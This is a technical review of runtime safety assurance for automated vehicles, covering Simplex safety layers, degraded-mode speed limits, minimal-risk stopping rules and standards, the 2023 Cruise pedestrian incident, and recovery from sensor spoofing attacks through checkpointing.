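Bansal and colleagues tested the classical detector on 16 clear-weather, real-road scenes recorded by Waymo. The scenes contained 7,565 labeled instances of obstacles that posed a collision risk, and the automatic evaluation counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to the detector splitting a vehicle into pieces, so they counted no missed obstacles. This is strong evidence that the detector works in clear weather, though it depends partly on the researchers' own judgment of those 163 cases.

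They also ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stationary vehicle, at speeds from 5 to 40 meters per second and distances from 10 to 100 meters. In a third of the runs, they made the learned detector miss the vehicle. Below the speed limit, the results matched those of full braking from the first moment, which is the best that braking can achieve. Above the limit, the safety layer allowed more collisions than immediate full braking.

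The guarantee covers only obstacles that the learned detector misses and that are stationary or moving away from the car. If a deer jumps into the road and the learned detector misses it, the safety layer brakes. Once the learned detector finds the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it. The researchers accept this because hitting the deer may be better than a more serious crash with another vehicle, and the safety layer can't determine when that is so.

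### Letting the two layers cooperate

Perception Simplex can only brake, and it has no information about lanes, so it may stop for a harmless object beside the road. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) is designed to reduce such stops by letting the learned layer and the safety layer exchange information.

The safety layer can have the learned layer plan again. A verification procedure checks each planned action against the safety constraints, such as the positions of obstacles. The car carries out an action that passes. If the action fails, the safety layer sends the constraints to the learned layer, which produces a second plan. The car follows the second plan if it passes and brakes if it doesn't.

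The proof that the selected action is safe rests on these assumptions:

- The verification procedure never passes an unsafe action, although it may reject a safe one.
- There is a set of states in which a safe fallback action is always available and leads to another state in the set. The vehicle starts in this set.
- The safety software is operating in the conditions for which engineers verified it.

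The car then carries out the first or second plan only if that plan has passed verification and is therefore safe. If neither has passed, the car uses the fallback action, which is assumed to be safe. The proof holds whatever plans the learned layer produces.

This argument covers one decision at a time. For the car to remain safe, every action it carries out must also leave it in a state from which it can recover, but the paper assumes this only for the fallback action. If the earlier car is traveling at 20 meters per second with an obstacle 61 meters ahead, holding its speed for another tenth of a second causes no collision, but it leaves the car 59 meters from the obstacle when it needs 60 meters to stop. The constraints must therefore also reject any action that would leave the car unable to stop in time.

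The safety layer can also use some results from the learned layer. Safety engineers normally forbid this, because an error in the learned software could then disable the check on it. Bansal and colleagues allow it only for functions that are independent of the one being checked. Lane detection qualifies because it neither uses the results of obstacle detection nor contributes to them. They exclude functions that feed into the learned obstacle detector, since one fault could then corrupt both the detector and the check, and functions that use the detector's results, since these would create a loop that their analysis doesn't cover.

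When it has lane information, the safety layer brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores those farther away. The researchers tested this in the driving simulator CARLA, in clear weather and without other traffic. They made the learned driving program miss a stationary obstacle and ran each combination of system and obstacle position ten times.

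| System | Collisions with an obstacle in the lane | Routes completed with an obstacle beside the lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned program alone | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Neither Simplex system completed the route when the obstacle was in the car's lane, because each run ended once the car stopped. The learned program used in CARLA couldn't accept constraints, so the researchers tested replanning in another simulator, nuPlan. There the car changed lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop and finish the route in 29 of 39 runs. Nobody has yet shown both kinds of cooperation working in one vehicle.

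Using lane information adds some risk. If lane detection wrongly places an obstacle in the next lane and the learned detector misses it, Synergistic Simplex only releases the throttle, whereas Perception Simplex would brake. The researchers' formulas give the probability of a system failure when both lane detection and obstacle detection are faulty. If each fault has a 50% chance of passing from one function to the next, that probability is 75% without a safety layer, 50% with Perception Simplex and 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex. The researchers consider this double fault outside the guarantee of both designs.

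How often both functions fail together therefore matters. In the CARLA tests, a single network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. Neither output was used to compute the other, but a dirty camera or an unfamiliar scene could cause errors in both.

### Commands that are safe but make the trip impossible

A command can be safe in the moment but still cause the trip to fail, for example by sending an automated car past a required stop, toward a closed area or on a detour that its battery can't support. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor that checks high-level commands before the car carries them out. The monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if any predicted state is unsafe or leaves the car unable to visit its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal within the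 remaining fuel budget. After a rejection, the car follows its lane at reduced speed.

In 108 simulated trips with faulty commands, this monitor raised the success rate from about 44% to 73%. A conventional Simplex monitor, which checked only driving safety, also achieved 44% and detected none of the faults that made a trip impossible. The result was similar in 36 trips with a learned controller, where success rose from 28% to 75%.

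Predicting further ahead improved results up to a point. With a one-step prediction, the success rate was 52% and the fallback acted about 17 times per trip. With four steps, the success rate was 72% and the fallback acted about five times. Predicting eight steps ahead brought almost no further improvement. In trips without faults, the monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it predicted.

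Most of the remaining problems lay in the fallback. It had acted in all 30 failed trips the researchers analyzed, and 24 of these included a failure of basic driving safety. The slow lane-following was evidently not a verified safety controller in the Simplex sense, so better detection alone would not have prevented those trips from failing.

### When the guarantee fails

A Simplex guarantee fails if the monitor and the backup use the same false data as the main controller. In the rover, the network, monitor and safety controller all used the same lidar measurements. The isolated compartments could protect the safety software from an intruder in the network's operating system, but not from someone feeding false signals to the lidar. Perception Simplex has the same weakness. If an attacker removes an obstacle from the lidar data, neither detector can find it there, and a phantom obstacle added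 to the data may make the safety layer stop the car. Bansal and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks, and the 2026 design assumes that all sensors work correctly.

Fog can affect both detectors too. Perception Simplex allows for this by reducing the assumed lidar range, as a rule of thumb by a factor of ten in haze and a hundred in dense fog. In dense fog, a 100-meter lidar would then have an assumed range of one meter, and the car would have to stop. The car also needs an estimate of the visibility, which Perception Simplex leaves to other methods.

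The guarantee also fails if the model of the vehicle is wrong. If ice reduces the available braking from 4 to 1 meter per second squared, the car in the earlier example needs 210 meters to stop instead of 60. A monitor that still uses the old figure will hand over 150 meters too late. Wang and colleagues show that physical damage can have a similar effect, using a wheeled cart that balances a pendulum. Wheel damage increases friction, so the recoverable region calculated for the undamaged cart may no longer be valid.

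One solution is to add a second monitor that estimates how far the vehicle's motion departs from the model. The system switches to the backup when this departure exceeds a threshold or when the vehicle is about to leave the recoverable region. The backup compensates for the departure, and engineers allow for the remaining error when they calculate its recoverable region. This works only for departures within limits that they set in advance. It also assumes that the sensors and actuators work properly, so it does not cover a car with failed brakes.

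Finally, the vehicle may already be outside the recoverable region when the backup takes over, for example because a pedestrian steps out from behind a truck or cargo falls onto the road. If an obstacle appears 40 meters ahead of the car traveling at 20 meters per second, the car covers 10 meters before the brakes act and hits the obstacle at about 12.6 meters per second (46 km/h). The backup can't prevent this collision, but braking is still worthwhile because it removes about 60% of the car's kinetic energy.

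Monitor thresholds can also be a weak point. Engineers may set them from test results, for example by finding how uncertain a detector can be before it starts to miss obstacles. Zheng and colleagues warn that such a threshold reflects past tests and is not a formal safety guarantee.

### The cost of needless interventions

In the CARLA test with an obstacle in the lane, the safety layer in Perception Simplex prevented every collision, but it also stopped the car in nine of ten runs when the obstacle was harmless. Its speed limit of 64 km/h would keep the simulated car off most highways. A longer proven detection range would raise the limit but would require a better lidar or a detector that engineers can verify at greater distances.

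Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of error occurs. Suppose a monitor makes ten checks a second and wrongly brakes in one check per million. It will brake needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. If the learned detector misses a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 hours, there will be about 360 needless stops for every necessary one. If one needless stop in a thousand causes a rear-end crash, the monitor will cause roughly one crash for every three it prevents. With a tenth as many false alarms, it would cause one for every 28 it prevents. But if the false-alarm rate stayed at its original level and the learned detector became ten times more reliable, the monitor would cause more crashes than it prevented.

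These rates are invented, and the experiments do not provide real ones. Because the experiments inject faults deliberately, they can measure how well a safety layer responds to a missed obstacle but not how often it would be needed. Estimating that frequency would take a very large amount of ordinary driving.

A milder first response reduces the harm from false alarms. Lowering the rover's speed near a wall added little to its travel time, and releasing the throttle for an obstacle in the next lane let Synergistic Simplex finish most of its routes. The vehicle must still have enough distance left for full braking. A car that coasts for one second at 20 meters per second travels up to 20 meters, so it must start responding up to 20 meters farther from the obstacle.

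## Driving with reduced capability and bringing the vehicle to a stop

A car that has lost a sensor can often keep driving if it slows down enough to stop within the range of its remaining sensors.

### How sensing range limits speed

The formula that set the speed limit for Perception Simplex also works for a car that has lost a sensor. If T is the delay before the brakes act, a is the deceleration and D is the remaining sensing range, the limit is

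v = √((aT)² + 2aD) − aT

With the earlier delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 meters per second squared, a car with a sensor range of 150 meters can travel at up to about 33 meters per second (118 km/h) and still stop within that range. If the lidar fails and the remaining sensors reach only 60 meters, this 60% loss of range lowers the maximum speed by about 40%, to 20 meters per second (72 km/h).

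The limit drops at once, but the car needs time to slow down. From 30 meters per second, it takes three seconds and about 78 meters to reach 20 meters per second. Just before the failure, the sensors covered 150 meters of road, and a car at 30 meters per second can stop in 127.5 meters. Prompt braking therefore keeps the car within the stretch it has already checked for stationary obstacles, although it may get little warning of a vehicle that moves into that stretch after the failure. Braking at 2 meters per second squared would be less likely to surprise the driver behind, but for part of the way the car could not stop within the checked stretch.

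The formula assumes a stationary obstacle. On a two-lane road without a barrier, an oncoming car may be overtaking in the vehicle's lane, and both then have to stop within the 60 meters. If they share that distance equally, the limit is about 13.6 meters per second (49 km/h).

Slowing down also makes lane changes harder. Suppose the car's rear radars reach 80 meters and the car needs five seconds of warning before it changes lanes. A vehicle closing in at more than 16 meters per second covers the 80 meters in less than five seconds. If traffic in the next lane moves at 30 meters per second, the car should change lanes before its own speed falls below 14 meters per second.

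### Turning lost equipment into driving limits

Engineers can work out such limits in advance and store them in the car. The table below gives examples for a highway with its shoulder on the right. The limits on maneuvers after a sensor failure mostly follow *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* (2026), a study from Keio University in Japan. The speeds come from the formula above, with a range of 150 meters and braking at 4 meters per second squared unless a row gives other values. The limits on roads are illustrative.

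| What the car has lost | Highest speed | Maneuvers | Roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range forward sensing, with 60 m remaining | 20 m/s (72 km/h) | All, at the lower speed | Slower roads; highway only to the next exit |
| Lidar and left-side radars | 33 m/s (118 km/h) | No lane changes to the left | Current road, until it can stop on the right |
| Right-side camera | 33 m/s | No stop on the shoulder, because the car can't check it properly | Current road, to another stopping place |
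| Both forward cameras, and with them the lane markings | None; the car brakes to a stop | No lane keeping or lane changes | None |
| Half of the braking force (2 m/s² remaining) | 23.5 m/s (85 km/h) | Earlier braking and longer gaps | No steep descents |
| Part of the steering (1 m/s² of sideways acceleration remaining) | 20 m/s on a bend with a 400 m radius | Slow lane changes only | No tight bends or ramps |

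The steering limit comes from the sideways acceleration that a bend requires, which is the square of the speed divided by the bend's radius.

When two failures occur together, applying the stricter of their two speed limits is not always enough. A car with a sensing range of 60 meters may travel at up to 20 meters per second, and a car with half its braking force may travel at up to 23.5. A car with both problems needs 110 meters to stop from 20 meters per second, nearly twice its sensing range, so its limit is about 14.5 meters per second (52 km/h). The stored rules therefore have to cover combinations of failures, or the car has to recalculate the limit from its current sensing range and braking force.

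These calculations must also use a range that engineers have demonstrated for low obstacles, such as a tire on the road, and not only for trucks.

### The ladder of stops

A car that can't finish its trip can end it in several ways. The options at the top of the table below generally leave the car in a better place but require more working equipment.

| How the trip ends | What must still work | Remaining risk |
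|---|---|---|
| Continue to a depot | Nearly everything, including navigation and the handling of junctions and pedestrians | Another failure during a long drive |
| Leave at the next exit and park | Lane changes, navigation, and enough forward sensing for the ramp and the junction beyond it | Several kilometers in fast traffic, then crossing traffic |
| Stop on the shoulder | Steering, brakes, detection of lane markings, sensing to the side and rear, and a check that the shoulder is free | A collision during the lane change; a parked car beside fast traffic |
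| Stop in the lane | Steering, brakes, detection of lane markings and forward sensing | A rear-end collision; a blocked road, which is worse if many cars stop at once |
| Brake at once along a stored path | Brakes, steering, and a path that the main software calculated before it failed | An obstacle that has since moved onto the path; a hard stop that surprises following drivers |

If the steering or the lane detection has also failed, the car can only brake. ISO 23793-1, the standard for minimal risk maneuvers, covers this case (ISO, 2024). The Keio study describes the standard as having three types of maneuver: a straight stop with braking only, an in-lane stop with braking and steering, and a stop on the shoulder. A straight stop works poorly on a bend because the car leaves its lane. On a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 meters, a car braking from 30 meters per second with its wheels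 pointing straight ahead travels 113 meters before it stops and drifts 6.4 meters to the side, nearly two lane widths.

Driving further to reach a better stopping place is worthwhile only if a second failure on the way is unlikely enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a stop in a live lane carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious rear-end crash. Driving for half an hour to a depot would then be safer only if the remaining equipment caused a serious crash less than once in 500 hours. A ten-second move to the shoulder would be safer even with far less reliable equipment, as long as the lane change itself was safe. A car may therefore reasonably head for the shoulder with equipment that is too unreliable for a longer drive.

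A car may have to change its plan on the way, for example if another sensor fails before it reaches the shoulder. According to the Keio study, a shoulder stop is preferable to an in-lane stop under the ISO standard, and a car should generally not switch from a simpler maneuver to a more complex one. A car heading for the shoulder can stop in its lane instead, but once it has begun an in-lane stop, it should normally complete it.

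### Choosing a stop when several sensors have failed

The Keio researchers designed a method for choosing a maneuver after any combination of sensor failures. Their simulated car has one lidar, eight radars and four cameras. They first listed the information the car needs to stop: the lane markings, the condition of the shoulder, and the distance and speed of nearby vehicles. They then did a hazard and operability study, a standard method in which engineers ask what could happen if each item were missing or incomplete.

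Considering what information is missing, rather than which individual sensors have failed, keeps the number of cases manageable. For example, if the car can no longer detect vehicles on its left, it must not move left, whichever sensors have failed.

If either the lidar or the radar for an area fails, the car relies on the other. It subtracts that sensor's known error from the measured distance, so it treats other vehicles as closer than they may be, and it adjusts their speeds in the same cautious direction. If both fail, the area is blind, and the software places a virtual object there:

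- In a blind area ahead, the object is stationary. It takes the last recorded position of the vehicle in front, or a position 200 meters ahead if there was none.
- In a blind area behind, the object moves at the speed limit. It starts from the last recorded position of the following vehicle, or 80 meters back if there was none.
- In a blind neighboring lane, the object keeps pace with the car, which rules out a lane change.

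The car then assesses real and virtual objects in the same way. It calculates the time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed, and requires at least 5 seconds. It also calculates the time headway, which is the distance to the object ahead divided by the car's own speed, and requires at least 2 seconds. The headway rule catches cases where the closing speed is low but the gap is dangerously short. A car traveling at 30 meters per second, 20 meters behind a truck and closing at 1 meter per second, has 20 seconds to a collision but a headway of only 0.7 seconds.

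To stop before a virtual object ahead, the car needs a deceleration of

a = v² / (2 × 0.9 × d)

where v is its speed and d is the remaining distance to the object. The factor of 0.9 provides a 10% safety margin. The car applies at least 2 and at most 6 meters per second squared. If a real vehicle behind is less than 5 seconds from a collision, the car holds its speed for as long as the required deceleration stays below 4. Once it reaches 4, the car brakes anyway.

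The researchers tested the method in three highway scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA.

In the first scenario, the car loses its lidar and both forward radars while traveling at 25 meters per second. The vehicle in front was last recorded 100 meters ahead, and a following vehicle is 50 meters behind and moving at 27 meters per second. The car brakes for the virtual object but pauses three times to let the following driver react. These pauses use up most of the safety margin, and the car stops 1.3 meters before the virtual object. In the simulation, the car counts as stopped once it slows to 2 meters per second, though at the usual braking rate it would still travel another half a meter.

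In the second scenario, the car loses its lidar and rear radars while traveling at 22 meters per second. A vehicle it can no longer detect is 50 meters behind, traveling at 30 meters per second. The car mostly holds its speed for the first 5 seconds, braking only when the vehicle in front slows down, and then stops without a collision. For comparison, the researchers simulated a car that braked at a constant 4 meters per second squared from the start. The vehicle behind hit it after 2.75 seconds.

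A rough calculation explains the difference. The researchers assumed that the following driver notices a warning on the exterior display of the car ahead and brakes 2 seconds later. If the car ahead holds its speed, the gap shrinks by 16 meters before the following driver brakes and by another 8 meters while the speeds equalize, leaving 26 of the original 50 meters. If the car ahead brakes immediately, the following driver needs much more room.

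In the third scenario, the car is in the middle lane of a three-lane highway and loses its lidar and left-side radars. It can still detect traffic on its right, where a vehicle is approaching from behind. The car slows down, waits 7.5 seconds before moving into the right lane, and starts to move onto the shoulder about 4.5 seconds later. A simpler rule that made it stop in its lane after any lidar failure would have left it in the middle of the highway even though it could still reach the shoulder.

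These results support using whatever information remains, but they come from only a few situations, and only one of those included a comparison with an alternative method. The simulator supplied the positions and speeds of other vehicles directly, so the test did not cover the detection errors of real sensors. The researchers also specified in advance which sensors had failed. A real car would first have to detect and locate the faults, and a sensor may work badly without failing completely.

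The method can also increase the danger from real vehicles to avoid obstacles that may not exist. In the first scenario, the car brakes for a possible object ahead while another vehicle closes in from behind. The researchers prioritized the area ahead partly because of how traffic law assigns liability. They acknowledge that a closer or faster following vehicle would raise the risk of a rear-end collision and that this choice needs more study. A car could instead estimate how likely each blind area is to contain an obstacle and how severe each collision would be, but it would need good data on both.

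### What counts as a minimal risk condition

SAE J3016, which sets out the levels of automation, provides the standard definition of a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. According to the standard, how a level 4 or 5 system reaches this condition will vary with the failure, the operational design domain and the circumstances. The definition does not separate a car that stops in the middle of a highway because its driveshaft has just broken, which has done very well, from one that stops there when it could easily have reached the shoulder, which has done rather badly.

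Despite the name, the definition of a minimal risk condition requires only that the risk be reduced. The January version of BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), a glossary entry from the British standards body, referred to a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised," but the June version required only a condition that reduces the risk. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a European glossary, also refers to a stopped state that reduces the risk. Almost any stop could meet this definition if the alternative is to keep driving with a serious fault.

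The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, argues that this ambiguity undermines the distinction between levels 3 and 4. A level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition. If that means the best state the system can manage with its current abilities, every system that stops meets the requirement. A highway system that can only stop in its lane when the driver doesn't respond would then count as level 4, although it is the classic example of level 3.

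Smith proposes replacing the single term with two. The attainable condition is the best the automated driving system can achieve, given its own limits and those of the vehicle and the road. The expected condition is what it should achieve given only the limits of the vehicle and the road. Smith would normally expect a stop outside the traffic lanes.

If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car may be physically unable to reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition. The same is true if a blizzard makes the road impassable. But if a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, the car may have to stop in its lane because it can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. A stop in the lane is then the attainable condition, but the expected one is still a stop on the shoulder, because the car was otherwise able to get there. In Smith's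 view, the driving system has failed, even if it did the best it could.

This distinction matters most for redundancy. If the standard depends on what the system can still do, a manufacturer that installs fewer backup sensors has a lower standard to meet after a failure. Under Smith's proposal, the standard stays the same, so a vehicle that falls short after a failure because it lacks a backup has not met it. Smith stresses that an occasional failure may be acceptable, since no safety engineering is perfect.

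The proposal requires a clear boundary between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, which Smith admits is hard to draw. A brake actuator could belong to either, especially in a car not designed for a human driver. A sensible rule might treat any part the automated system needs to stop safely as part of the driving system. But a broken driveshaft would then be a failure of the driving system too, which would change how one of Smith's own examples is classified.

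Smith has also called for a hierarchy of stopping places, from an active lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a parking lot or the entrance of a hospital emergency department. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) similarly links stopping behavior to the state of the vehicle and its environment. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues also argue in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (2021) that a car needs a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions because it can lose its abilities in many ways. In December 2025, the industry group AVSC (2025) published a taxonomy of stopped conditions for driverless vehicles to give companies a common vocabulary.

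A hierarchy gives engineers and regulators something specific to check, but a fixed order can be wrong in some places. A narrow shoulder just past a blind bend may be more dangerous than a lane on a straight, slow road. The order is best treated as a default that the car may depart from when it has good evidence about the place.

### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted its rules for automated driving on June 24, 2026. They come in two versions with the same technical requirements, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognize one another's approvals. A new regulation of this kind binds every participating country that has not given notice that it disagrees or does not intend to apply it (United Nations, 2026). The other version is a global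 technical regulation, which takes effect through national law. Each participating country is expected to start its own process for incorporating some or all of such a regulation, according to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

Both versions divide automated driving features into two classes. ADSF-1 features rely on a fallback user, a person who must take over on request. If that person is unavailable or doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition. ADSF-2 features have no fallback user, so the system has to handle the whole fallback.

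The rules are much less specific about where the vehicle should stop. According to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the driving requirements specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state must be. Under the proposed guidance, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and perhaps its hazard lights. The guidance explains the rules but adds no obligations.

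SAE's April proposal, *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), argued that features in both classes must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules after they leave their operational design domain. SAE was correcting a draft passage that suggested ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard. Later that month, experts recommended dropping another passage about differences between the two classes because, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group had not fully explored those differences.

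Shortly before adoption, the experts also replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table in the annexes, and settled on a deceleration threshold of 4 meters per second squared in the global technical regulation. "Mitigated" is more accurate than "minimal" for a condition that only has to reduce risk, but it doesn't specify how much reduction is enough.

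Manufacturers have to report certain events after their vehicles go on sale, including a failure to achieve a mitigated risk condition when one was necessary. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the guidance for this requirement, objected to extending it to vehicles that stop, but in an unsafe place. SAE pointed out that the regulatory text did not require such reports or define an unsafe stopping place. It made the same argument about conflicts with other road users on the way to a successful stop.

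SAE was commenting on the April text. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists later changes to the fallback requirements and data recording, but none to the reporting annex. SAE reasonably argues that manufacturers can't consistently report something the rules don't define. But if SAE's reading is correct, regulators may receive few reports of cars stopping in dangerous places, and those reports would help them write a definition. A collision during the maneuver would presumably fall under other reporting rules, but a near miss might not.

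Work on the rules continues. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed that a vehicle should fall back to a mitigated risk condition when there is too little time to hand control to a person. The working group has left the role of remote assistance for later.

China's rules are more specific. Its mandatory standard for level 3 and 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a level 3 system must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk maneuver and must try to stop at the roadside. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe to reach. A level 4 system must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is.

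This is close to the hierarchy Smith recommends, but it doesn't include the idea of an expected condition. A severe failure of the driving system itself can apparently justify a stop in the lane, so a car with few backup sensors may meet the standard in a case Smith would count as a failure.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

A rule to stop at the roadside when possible works only if the car has correctly assessed its situation. On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco while trying to pull over. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the case for Cruise, and the engineering firm Exponent analyzed the car's data. Cruise published their findings in January 2024.

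A car with a human driver hit the pedestrian first and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, but it struck her at about 19 miles per hour (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped. Its software had detected a collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over out of traffic after such a collision, so it started moving again and dragged the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet (6 meters). It reached 7.7 miles per hour (12 km/h) before it stopped for good.

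This did not require a sensor failure. Exponent found that one of the car's side cameras had a view of the pedestrian's legs, but the software did not correctly identify or track her after the impact. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have realized that some kind of impact had occurred and would have investigated before driving on.

Pulling over would have been a sensible response to a minor side collision, since it clears the lane and moves the passengers away from traffic. But the software wrongly treated an uncertain diagnosis as reliable. The car had already come to a stable stop, then moved again to reach a location its rules ranked as better. Moving could help only if nobody was under or directly in front of the car, and the software had not established that.

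In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would remain stationary after collisions like this one. A stationary car may block traffic or be hit from behind. But when the software can't confidently identify the cause of an impact, waiting for a person to check is usually safer, because moving could injure someone trapped underneath, while other drivers can often see and avoid a stationary car.

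## Recovering control after a sensor attack

A fallback such as pulling over works only if the vehicle has a roughly correct estimate of its own position and speed. False sensor data can distort that estimate. To recover, the vehicle has to estimate its true state without the corrupted sensor and steer back to a safe state before a deadline.

In *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define recovery as a procedure that starts when a system's physical state no longer meets a chosen condition and aims to bring the system to a state that does. For a car, the condition could be standing still on the shoulder. They call recovery "shallow" if the usual controller keeps driving with repaired inputs, and "deep" if a dedicated recovery controller takes over, as in a Simplex design. They surveyed only 30 papers, published from 2014 to 2023, and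 note that research on detecting attacks is far more common.

### Checkpoints and roll-forward recovery

A checkpoint is a saved estimate of the vehicle's state. The vehicle saves checkpoints at regular intervals in protected memory, together with the commands it has sent to the steering, brakes and motor. After an attack alarm, it takes a checkpoint from before the attack and uses the saved commands to calculate where it should be now. It needs this calculation because, unlike ordinary software, a car can't recover by going back to an earlier state and repeating the work.

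Each step of the calculation has the form

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

Here x(k) is the vehicle's state at step k and u(k) is the command at that step. The table of constants A describes how the vehicle moves without a new command, and B describes the effect of the command. Repeating this step N times from a checkpoint that is N steps old gives the current state:

x(k) = Aᴺx(k−N) + Bu(k−1) + ABu(k−2) + … + Aᴺ⁻¹Bu(k−N)

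For example, suppose a checkpoint from three seconds ago gives a car's speed as 20 meters per second. The saved commands show two seconds at constant speed and then one second of braking at 2 meters per second squared. The car should now be 59 meters past the checkpoint position and traveling at 18 meters per second, even if its satellite receiver gives different values.

*A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sridhar, Ivanov and colleagues, 2022) extends this method from simple linear systems to vehicles with several control loops and more complicated motion. If the detector identifies the affected parts of the state, the vehicle can replace only those and keep the rest. All parts of a checkpoint should come from the same moment, because at 30 meters per second, combining a position with values recorded a tenth of a second later introduces a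 3-meter error. In a simulated ground robot, the method estimated the state much more accurately than a standard Kalman filter that kept using the false data.

### How old the checkpoint must be

An attack begins before the alarm, so the latest checkpoints may already contain false data. The vehicle must discard any data saved within the longest detection delay before the alarm and recover from an older checkpoint.

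*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2024) measured how long a cumulative-sum detector took to detect attacks on drones and rovers. It took at most 3.3 seconds to detect slow attacks on all sensors at once, but up to 15 to 18 seconds to detect slow attacks on satellite positioning alone. The paper's recovery system, DeLorean, therefore saves states in consecutive windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds, depending on the vehicle. After an alarm, it discards the current window and uses the previous one.

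A window this long doesn't guarantee that the saved states are clean, because an attack can begin near the end of one window and cause an alarm in the next. In one simulated test, a gradually increasing attack began at 10 seconds and the alarm came at 25 seconds. By then the drone had strayed 3.28 meters and DeLorean had saved corrupted states. The drone still recovered, but a car that strayed this far sideways would be almost a full lane off course. A safer rule is to start recovery from a state older than the longest detection delay, even if the previous window contains newer ones.

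Older checkpoints are less likely to contain corrupted data, but errors have more time to grow. If the saved speed is off by 0.1 meters per second, the calculated position is off by 1 meter after 10 seconds. An error of 0.1 meters per second squared in the modeled acceleration, perhaps from a slight slope, causes a position error of 5 meters in the same time. Heading errors are the most serious for lane keeping. At 30 meters per second, a heading error of half a degree shifts the calculated position sideways by 0.26 meters per second. At that rate, the error exceeds the 0.85 meters of clearance a mid-size car has on each side in a freeway lane after just over three seconds.

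A 15-second roll-forward is therefore unlikely to keep a car in its lane without a healthy sensor, such as a camera that can detect the lane markings, to correct the estimate. Sridhar and colleagues calculate limits on the error and on how long their method can tolerate false data, after which they stop using the recovered estimate. The limits depend on assumptions about the noise and the vehicle's motion.

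### The recovery deadline

Reachability analysis computes every state the vehicle could reach from its current state. It starts with all the current states consistent with the uncertain estimate and projects them forward in small time steps, allowing for disturbances and for every command the vehicle might receive. This set of possible states usually grows with time. The recovery deadline is the moment when the set first includes an unsafe state, such as a position outside the lane.

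Suppose a car's calculated position is in the center of its lane but may be wrong by 0.2 meters, and the car may be drifting sideways at 0.1 meters per second. False data could also make its controller accelerate it sideways at up to 0.3 meters per second squared. After t seconds, its distance from the center could be as much as

0.2 + 0.1t + 0.15t²

meters. This reaches 0.85 meters after about 1.8 seconds. The recovery controller has to take over earlier, because the car would by then be moving outward at 0.6 meters per second. If the controller can accelerate the car back toward the center at 2 meters per second squared, it must start within about 1.6 seconds.

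A better estimate of the car's initial position allows more time for recovery. If that position could be wrong by 0.5 meters, the deadline would fall from 1.8 to 1.2 seconds. These are worst-case figures. The car may well stay in its lane for longer, but the recovery controller can't rely on that.

### Planning the return

A linear-quadratic controller chooses commands that balance a quick return against gentle steering and braking. It minimizes the total cost

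J = Σ [(x − x*)ᵀQ(x − x*) + uᵀRu]

over the planned steps, where x* is the target state. The table Q sets the penalty for being away from the target, and R sets the penalty for strong commands. The mathematics produces a simple rule in which the command depends on how far the estimated state is from the target.

For a car e meters left of the lane's center and moving left at v meters per second, one choice of penalties produces a sideways acceleration of −(e + 1.41v). Multiplying the penalty for sideways error by 16 changes this to −(4e + 2.83v). If the car starts 0.5 meters off center with no sideways speed, the initial acceleration rises from 0.5 to 2 meters per second squared, and the car returns in half the time.

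This basic controller doesn't impose a deadline or prevent the car from crossing the lane's edge on the way. Engineers have to choose penalties that meet both requirements, or add the requirements as separate constraints. The result also depends on the state estimate: if the rolled-forward position is wrong by half a meter, the controller will steer the car to a point half a meter from the center.

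### What the main methods trust and guarantee

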